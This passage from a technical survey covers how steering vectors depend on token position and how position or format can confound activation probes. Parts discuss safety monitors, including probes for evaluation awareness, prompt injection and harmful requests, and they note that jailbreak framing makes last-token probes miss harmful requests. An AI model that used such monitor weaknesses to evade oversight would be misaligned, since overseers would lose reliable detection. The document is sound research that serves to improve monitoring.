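The shift towards the original letter was larger under all five new letterings. The judgement probably has some influence as well, because four of the five values in the last column are clearly higher than they would be if the vectors acted only on letters. If each vector raised one letter, lowered another by the same amount and left the third alone, the values averaged over the three pairs of labels would be about −1.5 in the two rows where all three letters change meaning, and 0 in the three rows where two letters swap.

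An option's letter might also be a proxy for its row. To separate the two, Gao, Peng and colleagues crossed six letterings with six row orders and three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), for 108 conditions in all. In every model, the effect depended more on the identifier than on the row. It also carried over from C to Z and 3, though more weakly, so it depends partly on the identifier's place in its set and partly on the identifier itself. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the model has an abstract variable for "third option".

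The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers built the vectors at the end of the scenario, before the options appear, but still injected them just before the answer. The shift towards the original letter, now measured in probability, fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Rescaling the vectors to equal length made no difference. Causal attention explains most of this, because an activation at the end of the scenario can't reflect how the options are lettered later. A vector built there carries no information about the lettering, but someone would still have to show that it changes the model's judgement.

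The effect of a steering vector also depends on the layer. Vectors of equal length had slightly more effect on the judgement than on the letter when applied halfway through the models, but clearly more effect on the letter at three-quarters of the depth. The component of the late vectors that most directly changes the letters' scores had 15.4% of their squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect.

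The result has exceptions. Qwen's answers followed the judgement more than the letter across the 108 conditions, and again on a task about whether one sentence implies another. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, the models' combined results favoured the judgement under every new lettering. But that experiment steered the middle layers, while the main NormBank experiment steered late ones, so the layer may explain part of the difference.

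Testing a steering vector only on multiple-choice answer letters can mislead you about how it affects free text. Among published vectors for Llama 2, the refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusal in free text, while the sycophancy vector worked only in free text.

### Why equal strength is unfair

Once the vector is fixed, the injection position can still change how strong it may be. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, always built their vectors at the last prompt token and tried four injection rules. For each rule they looked for the smallest strength at which most outputs became corrupted, meaning nonsensical, broken or heavily repetitive:

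| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

At *α* = 3, steering all tokens is at its limit, while steering only the last prompt token is at 6% of its limit in Gemma and under 4% in Llama. If a researcher compared the rules at this strength, the last token would seem to have little influence on behaviour. A comparison at *α* = 50 would instead put steering all tokens at a disadvantage, because the model writes nonsense whenever all of its prompt tokens are steered.

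Equalising the total amount added doesn't help either. With a 20-token prompt and a 32-token reply, Gemma's limits allow a total of 100 on the whole prompt, 50 on the last prompt token alone and 1,600 on the output. Tokens evidently differ in how much change they tolerate. One possible reason is that many models attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, and steering the whole prompt alters those tokens.

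A fairer method is to sweep the steering strength separately for each rule, measure both the behaviour and the damage, and compare the rules at equal damage. The limits in the table are a rough version of this. Gao, Zhang and colleagues capped replies at 32 tokens, so they would have missed corruption that builds up later. Such corruption seems most likely when every output token is steered.

Steering strengths transfer poorly between models, as they do between token positions. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, used vectors of length 1 and settled on strengths of 2 to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma 2 2B.

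### The word before the question mark

Even neighbouring tokens can give different results. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions and tend to put the right answer under certain letters. They took 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B had made A the right answer, and steered the model towards B during the question, before it wrote any options.

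At the penultimate token of the question, the best setting changed the answer from A to B in just over 22% of cases. At the final token, usually a question mark, the best setting did so in about 16% to 17% of cases, and the results varied more between layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that vectors built at a question mark are less informative because its activations vary little in meaning.

Their own probes make that explanation less convincing. In most of the models they tested, the final token was among the best positions for predicting which letter the answer would get. However, the probes were nonlinear, so they might rely on information in a form that a single added vector can't use.

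The researchers built and injected each vector at the same token, so the experiment can't separate the effect of where a vector is built from the effect of where it is injected. Building a vector at each token and injecting it at the other would show whether the question mark is a bad place to build vectors or a bad place to inject them.

The 22% figure also calls for caution because it required a steering strength of *α* = 400, or 400 times the average difference between the two groups of activations. Random vectors of the same length moved 8% to 10% of answers from A to B, so a good part of the shift may come from disturbing the model in any direction. In some steered outputs, the answer moved to B because the model wrote a different question, not because it reordered the original options. For example, a question about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent, with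 Asia as option B.

### Steering only the first tokens

Most steering methods add the vector at every generated token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested whether adding it at only one token or five consecutive tokens is sufficient. Their method, prefix steering, starts at the last prompt token. They used two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment and politeness, and writing the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text.

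They chose a separate strength for each length of steering, which avoids the unfair comparison at equal *α*. In one test on OLMo 3 7B, they used the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Steering only a short prefix kept most of the safety effect of steering throughout and lowered the MMLU-Pro score less. The pattern was similar in most of the other settings, although steering throughout sometimes gave stronger control.

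The steering strength could only be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. If continuous steering works best at a strength between two of these, the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Prompting was also competitive. It did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers.

Zhu and Zhu also worked out how much extra strength makes up for steering fewer tokens. For one attention head and one later token, the single-token strength that best imitates weaker steering at many tokens is:

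single-token strength = strength at many tokens × (total attention on the steered tokens / attention on the single token)

If five steered tokens each get 4% of the attention, matching their combined effect by steering only one of them takes five times the strength. If the last prompt token gets 12% and the other four get 2% each, steering only the last one takes 20/12, or about 1.7 times the strength. The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. The weights also differ between heads and between later tokens, so no single strength can match the effect for all of them. On OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the smallest average difference in head outputs among those tested. Zhu and Zhu don't recommend using it, because imitating continuous steering would probably reproduce its drawbacks too.

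### Steering a random subset

*A Coin Flip Per Token* chooses positions at random, setting *m*ₜ to 1 at each token with probability *p*. It chooses the steering strength once, for steering at every token, and uses that strength for every *p*. With *p* at 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering at every token. Making neutral text sound fearful or sad required steering at more tokens, with over 75% of the effect reached by *p* = 0.7.

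Fluency suffered less when fewer tokens were steered. In the toxicity test on Gemma 2 2B, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text) both rose steadily with the share of steered tokens. All of these experiments used safeguards such as restoring each activation's original length. Without the safeguards, perplexity on a subset of the Gemma test was about 82 instead of 30.

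Eshraghi and colleagues compared the random gate with one that steers an opening block of 32 or 64 tokens. The block gate tosses its coin once per text, so at *p* = 0.5 half of the texts get no steering at all. At equal *p* it therefore steers far fewer tokens. These three settings on Gemma 2 2B steer about the same share:

| Gate | Tokens steered | Drop in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
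| Random tokens, *p* = 0.3 | 28.7% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 64 tokens, *p* = 0.5 | 26.1% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| First 32 tokens, *p* = 0.9 | 27.4% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

Neither gate does better on both tasks, and the differences in the fear column are small compared with the reported spread of about 0.02. The block gate's averages also include the texts it left unsteered, so dividing by *p* gives the effect in the texts it steered. For the 32-token block, toxicity in those texts fell by 0.20 to 0.26 across the five values of *p* in the paper, close to the 0.263 that the random gate achieved by steering 87% of tokens. The effect on fear was only 0.08 to 0.12, compared with 0.251 for the random gate. This suggests that steering early in a text achieves most of the reduction in toxicity, but that a fearful tone needs steering throughout.

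### Letting the activations decide when to steer

A random gate is as likely to steer a token that already fits the target as one that doesn't. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) fixes the steering strength and the share of tokens steered, so that gates differ only in which tokens they pick. Both of the paper's new gates measure how far each activation already points in the desired direction. The simpler one steers a token whenever this alignment falls below a threshold.

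The other gate, CLABS, also takes the recent past into account. Let *e*ₜ be the shortfall in alignment at token *t*, and *r*ₜ a running average of it. The probability of steering the token is:

*p*ₜ = *p*₀ + *k*₁ · *e*ₜ + *k*₂ · *r*ₜ, with *r*ₜ = (1 − *γ*) · *r*ₜ₋₁ + *γ* · *e*ₜ

The gate limits the result to between 0 and 1. With *p*₀ = 0.2, *k*₁ = 0.1, *k*₂ = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.2, a token with a shortfall of 1 has a 34% chance of being steered if it follows a stretch of tokens with no shortfall. The chance rises to 48% if it is the tenth token in a row with a shortfall of 1, whereas the threshold gate would treat the two tokens alike.

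This kind of feedback can overshoot and oscillate. The paper derives settings that keep CLABS stable, assuming that alignment responds linearly to steering. That assumption may not hold in real text generation.

On two base models and three target behaviours, the new gates changed behaviour more than the other gates did when steering the same share of tokens. Their lead was widest when that share was small, where CLABS did best. They also preserved fluency best. In the toxicity task, at every share tested, two judges preferred their outputs to the unsteered model's for following instructions.

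*Right Token, Right Time* attributes the advantage to choosing the right moments, and the design supports this because it fixes the steering strength and the share of tokens steered. Still, a gate that responds to activations may steer mostly at certain positions, such as the start of a reply. Steering at the same token positions in unrelated texts would show how much of the gain comes from position alone.

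### From an effective position to a mechanism

When a steering vector works at one token position, the model's later computation is sensitive to that change at that token. This causal evidence is stronger than what a probe can give, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the token in that way. The vector might work equally well at other positions, and the success of random gating suggests that for toxicity it often does. When the vector is scaled to 50 or 400 times the natural difference between two groups of prompts, the model may also be responding to an activation that no ordinary text would produce.

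Removing a direction is better evidence of what the model normally relies on if the researcher removes it at one position at a time. Arditi and colleagues removed theirs at every token and layer, so their result shows that refusal depends on the direction somewhere in the computation, but not where.

Zhu and Zhu leave open two explanations for why steering at the last prompt token has a lasting effect. Steering may change a lasting internal state that later tokens keep accessing through attention, or it may change the first words of the reply, which then shape the rest. In their refusal example, the steered model writes "Sorry" and continues to refuse without further steering. The first words alone could explain this, because models tend to continue a reply in the way it began, as they do when someone supplies the opening of a harmful answer. The first words are a less obvious explanation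 for the maths tasks, where brief steering at the start changed the format of an answer that came after the reasoning.

Giving the steered opening to an unsteered model would help show whether the effect comes from the text or from the steered activations. If that model continues in the same way, the text is enough to produce the effect. The reverse test is to steer the last prompt token and then force the model to begin with its unsteered words. If the behaviour still changes, the activations must cause at least part of the effect.

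## Testing whether a result depends on token position

To find out whether a result depends on token position, researchers have to move the same content to a new position and see whether the result survives. A thorough test has seven steps:

1. State the positions over which the claim should hold.
2. Fit a baseline on position, length and format alone.
3. Move the same content to other places.
4. Match examples for length and token type.
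5. Train at each position and test at every other.
6. Repeat the test on an unseen template.
7. Report the tokens used in training and in testing.

Most of these steps apply to steering vectors and circuits as well as probes.

Which failures matter depends on the range of positions a claim is stated to cover. A probe's failure at the assistant header counts against the claim that it detects harmful requests in general, but not against the claim that it detects them at the last user token of one chat template. The claim should state its range separately for index, order and slot.

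### Baselines that never see an activation

A position baseline is a classifier whose only inputs are facts such as a token's index, the length of the text and the speaker's role. If the baseline predicts the label as well as the probe does, the probe's score is not evidence that the activations represent the concept.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used baselines of this kind to study a tool that turns an activation into a short written explanation. Each explanation takes about 130 tokens to write, so an auditor would like to know in advance which tokens are worth explaining. The researchers tested 13 signals from the model's own computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token, as predictors of which explanations would mention a threat. They compared these signals with two regressions that needed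 no access to the model:

| Predictor | AUROC across 14 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Index and transcript length | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| Best single signal from the model | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Index and chat structure | 0.65 to 0.94 |

Chat structure predicted the labels better than the best signal did in 12 of the 14 combinations. Index and length alone scored below 0.6 in 11 of them, so a researcher who had checked only those would have missed how well chat structure predicts the labels. The comparison somewhat favours the baselines, because the researchers fitted them to the labels but chose only the direction of each signal.

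Pooling scores over many texts can also hide a dependence on format. Torrielli and colleagues measured the disagreement between attention heads in a set of honest and lying conversations. Its AUROC was 0.717 over all tokens, but 0.510 when they calculated it within each conversation and averaged the results. They attribute the higher figure to a difference between chat roles.

An auditor who only wants to know where to look can still use chat structure. On three of the four datasets, explaining only the 5% of tokens ranked highest by chat structure found a relevant explanation at least 95.8% as often as explaining every token. The method relies on threats staying in the same part of the conversation, as they did within each of these datasets.

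A probe can add information even when a baseline outperforms it. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) studies whether sentence embeddings encode the number of propositions in a sentence. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.810 with that number, higher than two of the three probes. When the researchers controlled for token count, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while token count had none. Both comparisons are needed, because the raw correlations alone would have made the probes look useless.

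### What control tasks can and can't detect

The best-known control for probes addresses a different problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe reads a property from a model's activations or simply learns the task itself. They trained probes to label parts of speech using ELMo, an early language model, and then gave the same kinds of probe a control task. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has one random label wherever it occurs, so a probe has to memorise the words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

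| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise nearly arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents as a standard baseline, can't detect a position confound, because the random labels don't depend on position. If harmful examples always come later in a conversation than harmless ones, a probe that detects only lateness will predict the real labels perfectly and the random ones poorly, so its selectivity will be high. At a fixed slot such as the assistant header, the token is the same in every prompt, so every example gets the same random label and the control task provides no useful comparison.

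*Probing via Prompting* (2022) separately objects that a representation may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. Activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its label.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, rebuilt the control for token position. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run that had to answer immediately, and labelled each activation by whether the resulting answer was correct. Activations from early in the reasoning produce correct answers more often, so a probe could predict the labels well from token position alone.

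Their origin control gives every activation at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the link to the individual question is gone. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
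|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The activations contain information about position, but the success rate at each position gives a probe only a small advantage over chance. Position therefore explains little of the main result. On one task, judging causes, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, which is 0.042 above the within-position control, so there is almost no effect to explain. Calculating the probe's AUROC only among activations at the same position would test this more directly than subtracting one AUROC from another.

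Shuffling labels token by token destroys any pattern they follow over the course of a text, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between texts. On a bracket-matching task, its control probes stayed at the 24% accuracy that position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100%.

### An example with two features

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The content *c* is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if not, and the slot *s* is 1 if the text is in the latest user message and 0 if it is in an earlier one. In the training data, every harmless example is (0, 0) and every harmful one is (1, 1). A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest example of each class, which here gives:

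*c* + *s* = 1

This boundary separates the training data perfectly, along with any test data arranged the same way. But harmful text in an earlier message, (1, 0), and harmless text in the latest message, (0, 1), both lie exactly on the boundary, so the probe can't classify either.

If the researcher trains on all four combinations and labels them by content, the boundary moves to *c* = 1/2:

| (*c*, *s*) | Label | *c* + *s* − 1 | *c* − 1/2 |
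|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | harmless | −1 | −1/2 |
| (1, 1) | harmful | +1 | +1/2 |
| (1, 0) | harmful | 0 | +1/2 |
| (0, 1) | harmless | 0 | −1/2 |

The new probe doesn't use the slot, which helped classify the original training points, so its boundary is closer to those points, at a distance of 0.5 instead of 0.71. With noisy data, a probe that doesn't depend on position may therefore score slightly lower on the original test set, and that isn't a reason to reject it.

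The slot often affects activations more than content does. If *s* were 3 instead of 1 in the latest message, the two original training points would give the boundary *c* + 3*s* = 5. The probe would then classify harmful text in an earlier message, which scores 1, as harmless, and harmless text in the latest message, which scores 9, as harmful. Training on all four combinations of content and slot would again give the boundary *c* = 1/2.

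In this example, adding only the harmless text in the latest message would move the boundary to *c* = 1/2. This is riskier with real data, because slot and label would still be correlated and a probe trained on noisy activations would probably keep some weight on the slot. Using equal numbers of all four combinations of slot and label removes the correlation.

### Moving content in practice

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran an experiment with this design on probes that are meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. Evaluation prompts usually look like benchmark questions and real users' prompts usually don't, so Devbunova built all four combinations of purpose and format. The probes read the last token of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of prompts they classed as evaluations:

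| Prompt | Trained on the two usual combinations | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

A probe trained on the usual data detected format, as in the example with a strong slot feature. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the distribution of lengths between the two usual combinations. Rewriting casual prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure also had almost no effect.

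It is less certain that training on all four succeeded. The casual evaluation prompts all came from one dialogue dataset and the real-use prompts all came from another collection, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. The sandbagging data had the same problem, because a question's source dataset almost determined its label. Testing the probe on casual evaluation prompts from a new source would help show whether it relies on the source.

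Researchers can randomise the position of content more simply when they write the prompts themselves. Enouen and Galhotra placed objects at random in each list, so a probe couldn't predict an object from its position.

Copies of the same content must also stay together, either all in the training data or all in the test data. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 56%.

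Replacing harmful text while keeping its surroundings can be as informative as keeping the harmful text and changing its surroundings. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a direction that detected malicious instructions planted in an agent's context also detected an unfamiliar style of attack with 96% accuracy. It never flagged a long harmless narrative, so it wasn't measuring length. But it flagged 98% of harmless instructions placed in the wrapper used for the attacks, so it was mostly detecting the presence of an inserted instruction.

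The researchers also found a weaker signal of harm. With the wrapper held fixed, malicious and harmless goals were still separable, with an average score of 0.97 across the layers tested, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.89 when the harmless goals also required actions with outside effects. Without the harmless instructions, the researchers could not have told the two signals apart.

### Matching length and token type

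Padding is an easy way to match lengths, but it changes the text. *Rift* (2026) measures how widely a model's activations spread over different directions, and reports a wider spread when the model lies. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, and longer texts have a wider spread anyway, so the researchers added repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched.

The ratio between the two spreads fell from 1.489 to 1.326, and the measure still separated all 20 pairs of prompts. The paper concludes that deception, not length, explains the gap. But length accounted for a third of the ratio's original excess over 1, and the lying prompts still contained role-play instructions where the honest ones had filler. Padding the honest prompts with an equally long instruction to play an honest character would have been a better match.

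Matching positions and lengths isn't enough if the tokens themselves are of different types. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, studied a common way of asking which layers of a model do what. Researchers disturb the early or late layers and compare the damage on two collections of text. With *D* for the loss of accuracy, the comparison is:

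interaction = [*D*(early, maths) − *D*(early, prose)] − [*D*(late, maths) − *D*(late, prose)]

A positive value seems to show that early layers specialise in maths. Li and colleagues compared 300 solutions to school maths problems with 300 Wikipedia articles. They disturbed a third of the layers at a time by moving each activation a fifth of the way towards the average for its layer, position and collection. They checked the model's prediction against the token three places ahead.

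The interaction was positive in all five models they examined. In the three they analysed fully, they split it by the type of token to predict:

| Tokens scored | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All types, weighted as in the prose | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |
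| All types, weighted as in the maths | +0.021 | +0.051 | +0.045 |

Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the target tokens in the maths and under 3% in the prose, yet it accounted for the whole positive effect. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths, whatever the correct token was, so accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The early layers appeared specialised only because disturbing the late ones happened to raise accuracy on whitespace.

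The last two rows of the table qualify the paper's title. Giving both collections the same shares of whitespace removes the effect for two models when those shares come from the prose, but for none when they come from the maths. Unequal shares are therefore not the whole problem, because the result depends on how much weight whitespace gets even when that weight is the same for both collections.

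Maths solutions often end with "The answer is" followed by a space and a number, so the whitespace effect might have come from position. To check, the researchers split each of 200 texts from each collection into quarters. The whitespace interaction was positive in every quarter for every model, ranging from 0.35 to 0.92. They also reweighted the maths results so that whitespace had the same distribution over the text as in the prose. The interaction was then 0.447 for Qwen, 0.791 for Llama and 0.626 for Gemma. The effect also held at least 17 tokens away from the final answer, so position can't account for it.

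Other pairs of collections had the same problem. The researchers rated each pair's risk in advance from its tokens alone. Among pairs rated high or medium risk, removing whitespace reversed all 14 positive results. The task was unusual because it matched each prediction to the token three places ahead, which probably made the problem worse than it would be in ordinary next-token prediction.

With ordinary next-token prediction and a different disturbance, Li and colleagues found a small positive effect for content words, from 0.009 to 0.015 in five models. The effect arose because the undisturbed models correctly predicted 61% to 88% of the content words in the maths but only 31% to 43% in the prose, so they had more correct answers to lose in the maths. When the researchers matched the two collections on the proportion of words predicted correctly, the effect fell to between −0.003 and +0.003.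 The comparison therefore needed to match this proportion as well as token type.

### Explanation methods that prefer certain positions

Feature attribution methods score each input token by how much it contributed to a model's output. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether six of these methods favour certain positions when position carries no information. They created three datasets of randomly labelled 20-token texts, such as random strings of commas and full stops. They trained two small language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on 8,000 texts from each dataset, training each model ten times with different random seeds. The models performed at about chance, as expected with random labels.

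For each of 1,000 test texts, the researchers recorded which token had the highest score. Without any preference, each position should come top 5% of the time. They measured the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. The table shows the range over the three datasets:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39–0.53 | 0.05–0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18–0.37 | 0.05–0.36 |
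| Integrated gradients | 0.11–0.23 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.17–0.31 | 0.09–0.34 |
| LIME | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.26 |

The plain gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as a token's vector changes, had the strongest preference in five of the six model-dataset combinations. In ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the first token in strings of commas and full stops.

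A model trained on random labels may still rely more on some token positions than others, even though no position predicts the class. A method that favours the first token might therefore be describing the model correctly. Disagreement between methods applied to the same models is stronger evidence of bias in the methods, because it shows that at least some of the preference comes from them. Two common checks of whether an explanation is faithful gave values near zero for all six methods, so they didn't reveal the plain gradient's position preference.

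The researchers then varied the position of real content by joining three sentences that all described causes, or three that didn't, in all six possible orders. The models classified these texts almost perfectly. If an explanation depends only on content, the most important sentence should come first, second and third equally often over the six orders. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causes. ModernBERT's explanations were mostly more even, although one explanation method was clearly uneven on texts with causes.

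These models have at most 149 million parameters and can attend to later tokens, so the same methods may be biased toward different positions in a chat model. Still, anyone who uses attribution scores to pick tokens for a probe, or to divide prompts into spans for a dataset schema, can run the reordering test first. It requires only texts whose parts can swap places without changing the answer.

### Reading a table of transfer between positions

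In a transfer table, each row is a token position where a probe was trained, and each column is a position where it was tested. Every cell should use the same texts and the same split. The diagonal shows how well each probe does at the position where it was trained.

A probe can fail at a new position because the signal is absent there, because the signal lies along another direction, or because the activations are only shifted by a constant. In the illustration below, each activation again consists of two numbers. A probe trained at position A flags any activation whose first number is above 1.

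| Position | Harmless | Harmful | AUROC of A's probe | AUROC after retraining | Flagged by A's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | harmful only |
| B (shifted) | (3, 0) | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 | everything |
| C (another direction) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | nothing |
| D (signal absent) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing |

Retraining distinguishes C from D, and centring identifies B. Centring subtracts the average activation at each position from every activation there. The first number then becomes −1 for harmless examples and +1 for harmful ones at both A and B, so a threshold of 0 separates the two classes at both positions. Centring doesn't help at C or D, where both classes have the same first number.

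AUROC within each cell would not show the failure at B, so each cell also needs a false-positive rate at the original threshold. If the researcher pools the two positions, the shift lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because harmless examples at B score 3 and harmful ones at A score 2.

Centring can also introduce errors, because the averages depend on the mix of harmful and harmless examples. If B had nine harmless examples for every harmful one, the average of its first number would be 3.2 instead of 4, and centring would put harmless examples at −0.2, only just below the threshold. Averaging only the harmless examples at each position avoids this. If all the examples at one position are harmful, subtracting their average removes the signal that the probe is meant to detect.

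Studies have found these failures in probes moved between versions of a model instead of between positions. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), retraining the probes on the updated model changed the median AUROC by no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-positive rate, which is the pattern at B. The paper also cites work on compressed models in which re-centring the activations recovered most of the lost detections.

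Mixed cases, in which the direction changes and information is also lost, are common. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while its model was trained to write code. The original probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and retraining the probe raised it to 0.792, recovering about half the loss. The paper warns that this recovery doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a new direction from that of lost information. A probe can also keep working after the direction changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC although the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

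A probe that finds no signal should score about 0.5, so scores well below that need a different explanation. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to recognise roles in pairs such as doctor and nurse, then tested them on driver and passenger. At the last token of the sentence, accuracy was about 0.28 to 0.32, even though a probe reached 0.989 within a single pair. At the token for the person, some of the same kinds of activation carried a direction shared between pairs. The paper attributes the below-chance scores to the probing set-up.

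A reversed direction is another possible cause. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) found that probes trained on late layers scored below chance on early ones, and that probe weights changed sign. Researchers should retrain the probe and check for near-copies across the train-test split before drawing conclusions about what the model represents.

If a retrained probe fails, the signal may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information at that position. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the worked examples in a prompt, but replacing the activation at that token with one from another task never changed the model's behaviour at any of 28 layers. Replacing the activations at all the example tokens together changed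 it in up to 96% of cases. A transfer table for steering should therefore have extraction positions as rows and injection positions as columns, and include some sets of several tokens.

### When a fixed-format monitor can accept a failure

Many monitors read the same slot of the same template every time. Such a monitor doesn't need a position-general probe, but some results should still rule it out:

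| Result | One slot, one template | Several positions or templates |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift by a constant elsewhere | acceptable if the developer sets the threshold at that slot | acceptable with centring or a threshold for each position |
| The signal has another direction elsewhere | acceptable if the developer trains the probe at that slot | needs separate probes or joint training |
| The signal is absent elsewhere | acceptable | not acceptable where the monitor relies on those positions |
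| A baseline on position, length and format does as well as the probe | not acceptable as evidence of harm | not acceptable as evidence of harm |
| Harmless content in the usual place of harmful content sets off the probe | not acceptable | not acceptable |

The last two failures matter even at a fixed slot, because the format is only partly fixed. The assistant header always comes at the end of the prompt, but users still decide how long the prompt is, how many messages come before it and what surrounds the request. Doda's last-token probes always read the same slot, but they still missed many harmful requests once jailbreak framing surrounded them. Developers can also rely on the header only if they control the template, as a company does when it adds the header on its own servers. Someone who releases a model's weights can't stop other people from using another format.

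### New templates and a record of the tokens

A probe that passes on one template should also be tested on another that was not used to train it or to choose its layer and threshold. Small differences can break a probe. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports that processing a chat template's output a second time duplicated the token that marks the start of the text. With the duplicate, a probe on Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.534, which is near chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the layer that the researchers' procedure selected.

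Changing one feature of the template at a time helps. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes on randomly initialised networks were 21–29% accurate on new text with numbered sentences. When the researchers removed the numbers, accuracy fell to 11–12%. But removing them also shortened the text and brought the sentences closer to the readout position, so the drop could come from the format, the positions or both. Replacing each number with a neutral label of the same token length would keep the positions fixed.

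Li and colleagues recommend storing each token's identity and its place in the text next to its score, which lets other researchers regroup the results without running the model again. For a probe, the record should also include:

- the exact template and system message, including any start and padding tokens
- the tokens used for training, for choosing the layer and threshold, and for testing
- the pooling rule and the distribution of text lengths

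Published descriptions often don't make clear which tokens a probe was trained on. Accounts of the standard deception probe, for example, disagree about this, and a researcher needs to know which account is right to repeat the position test.
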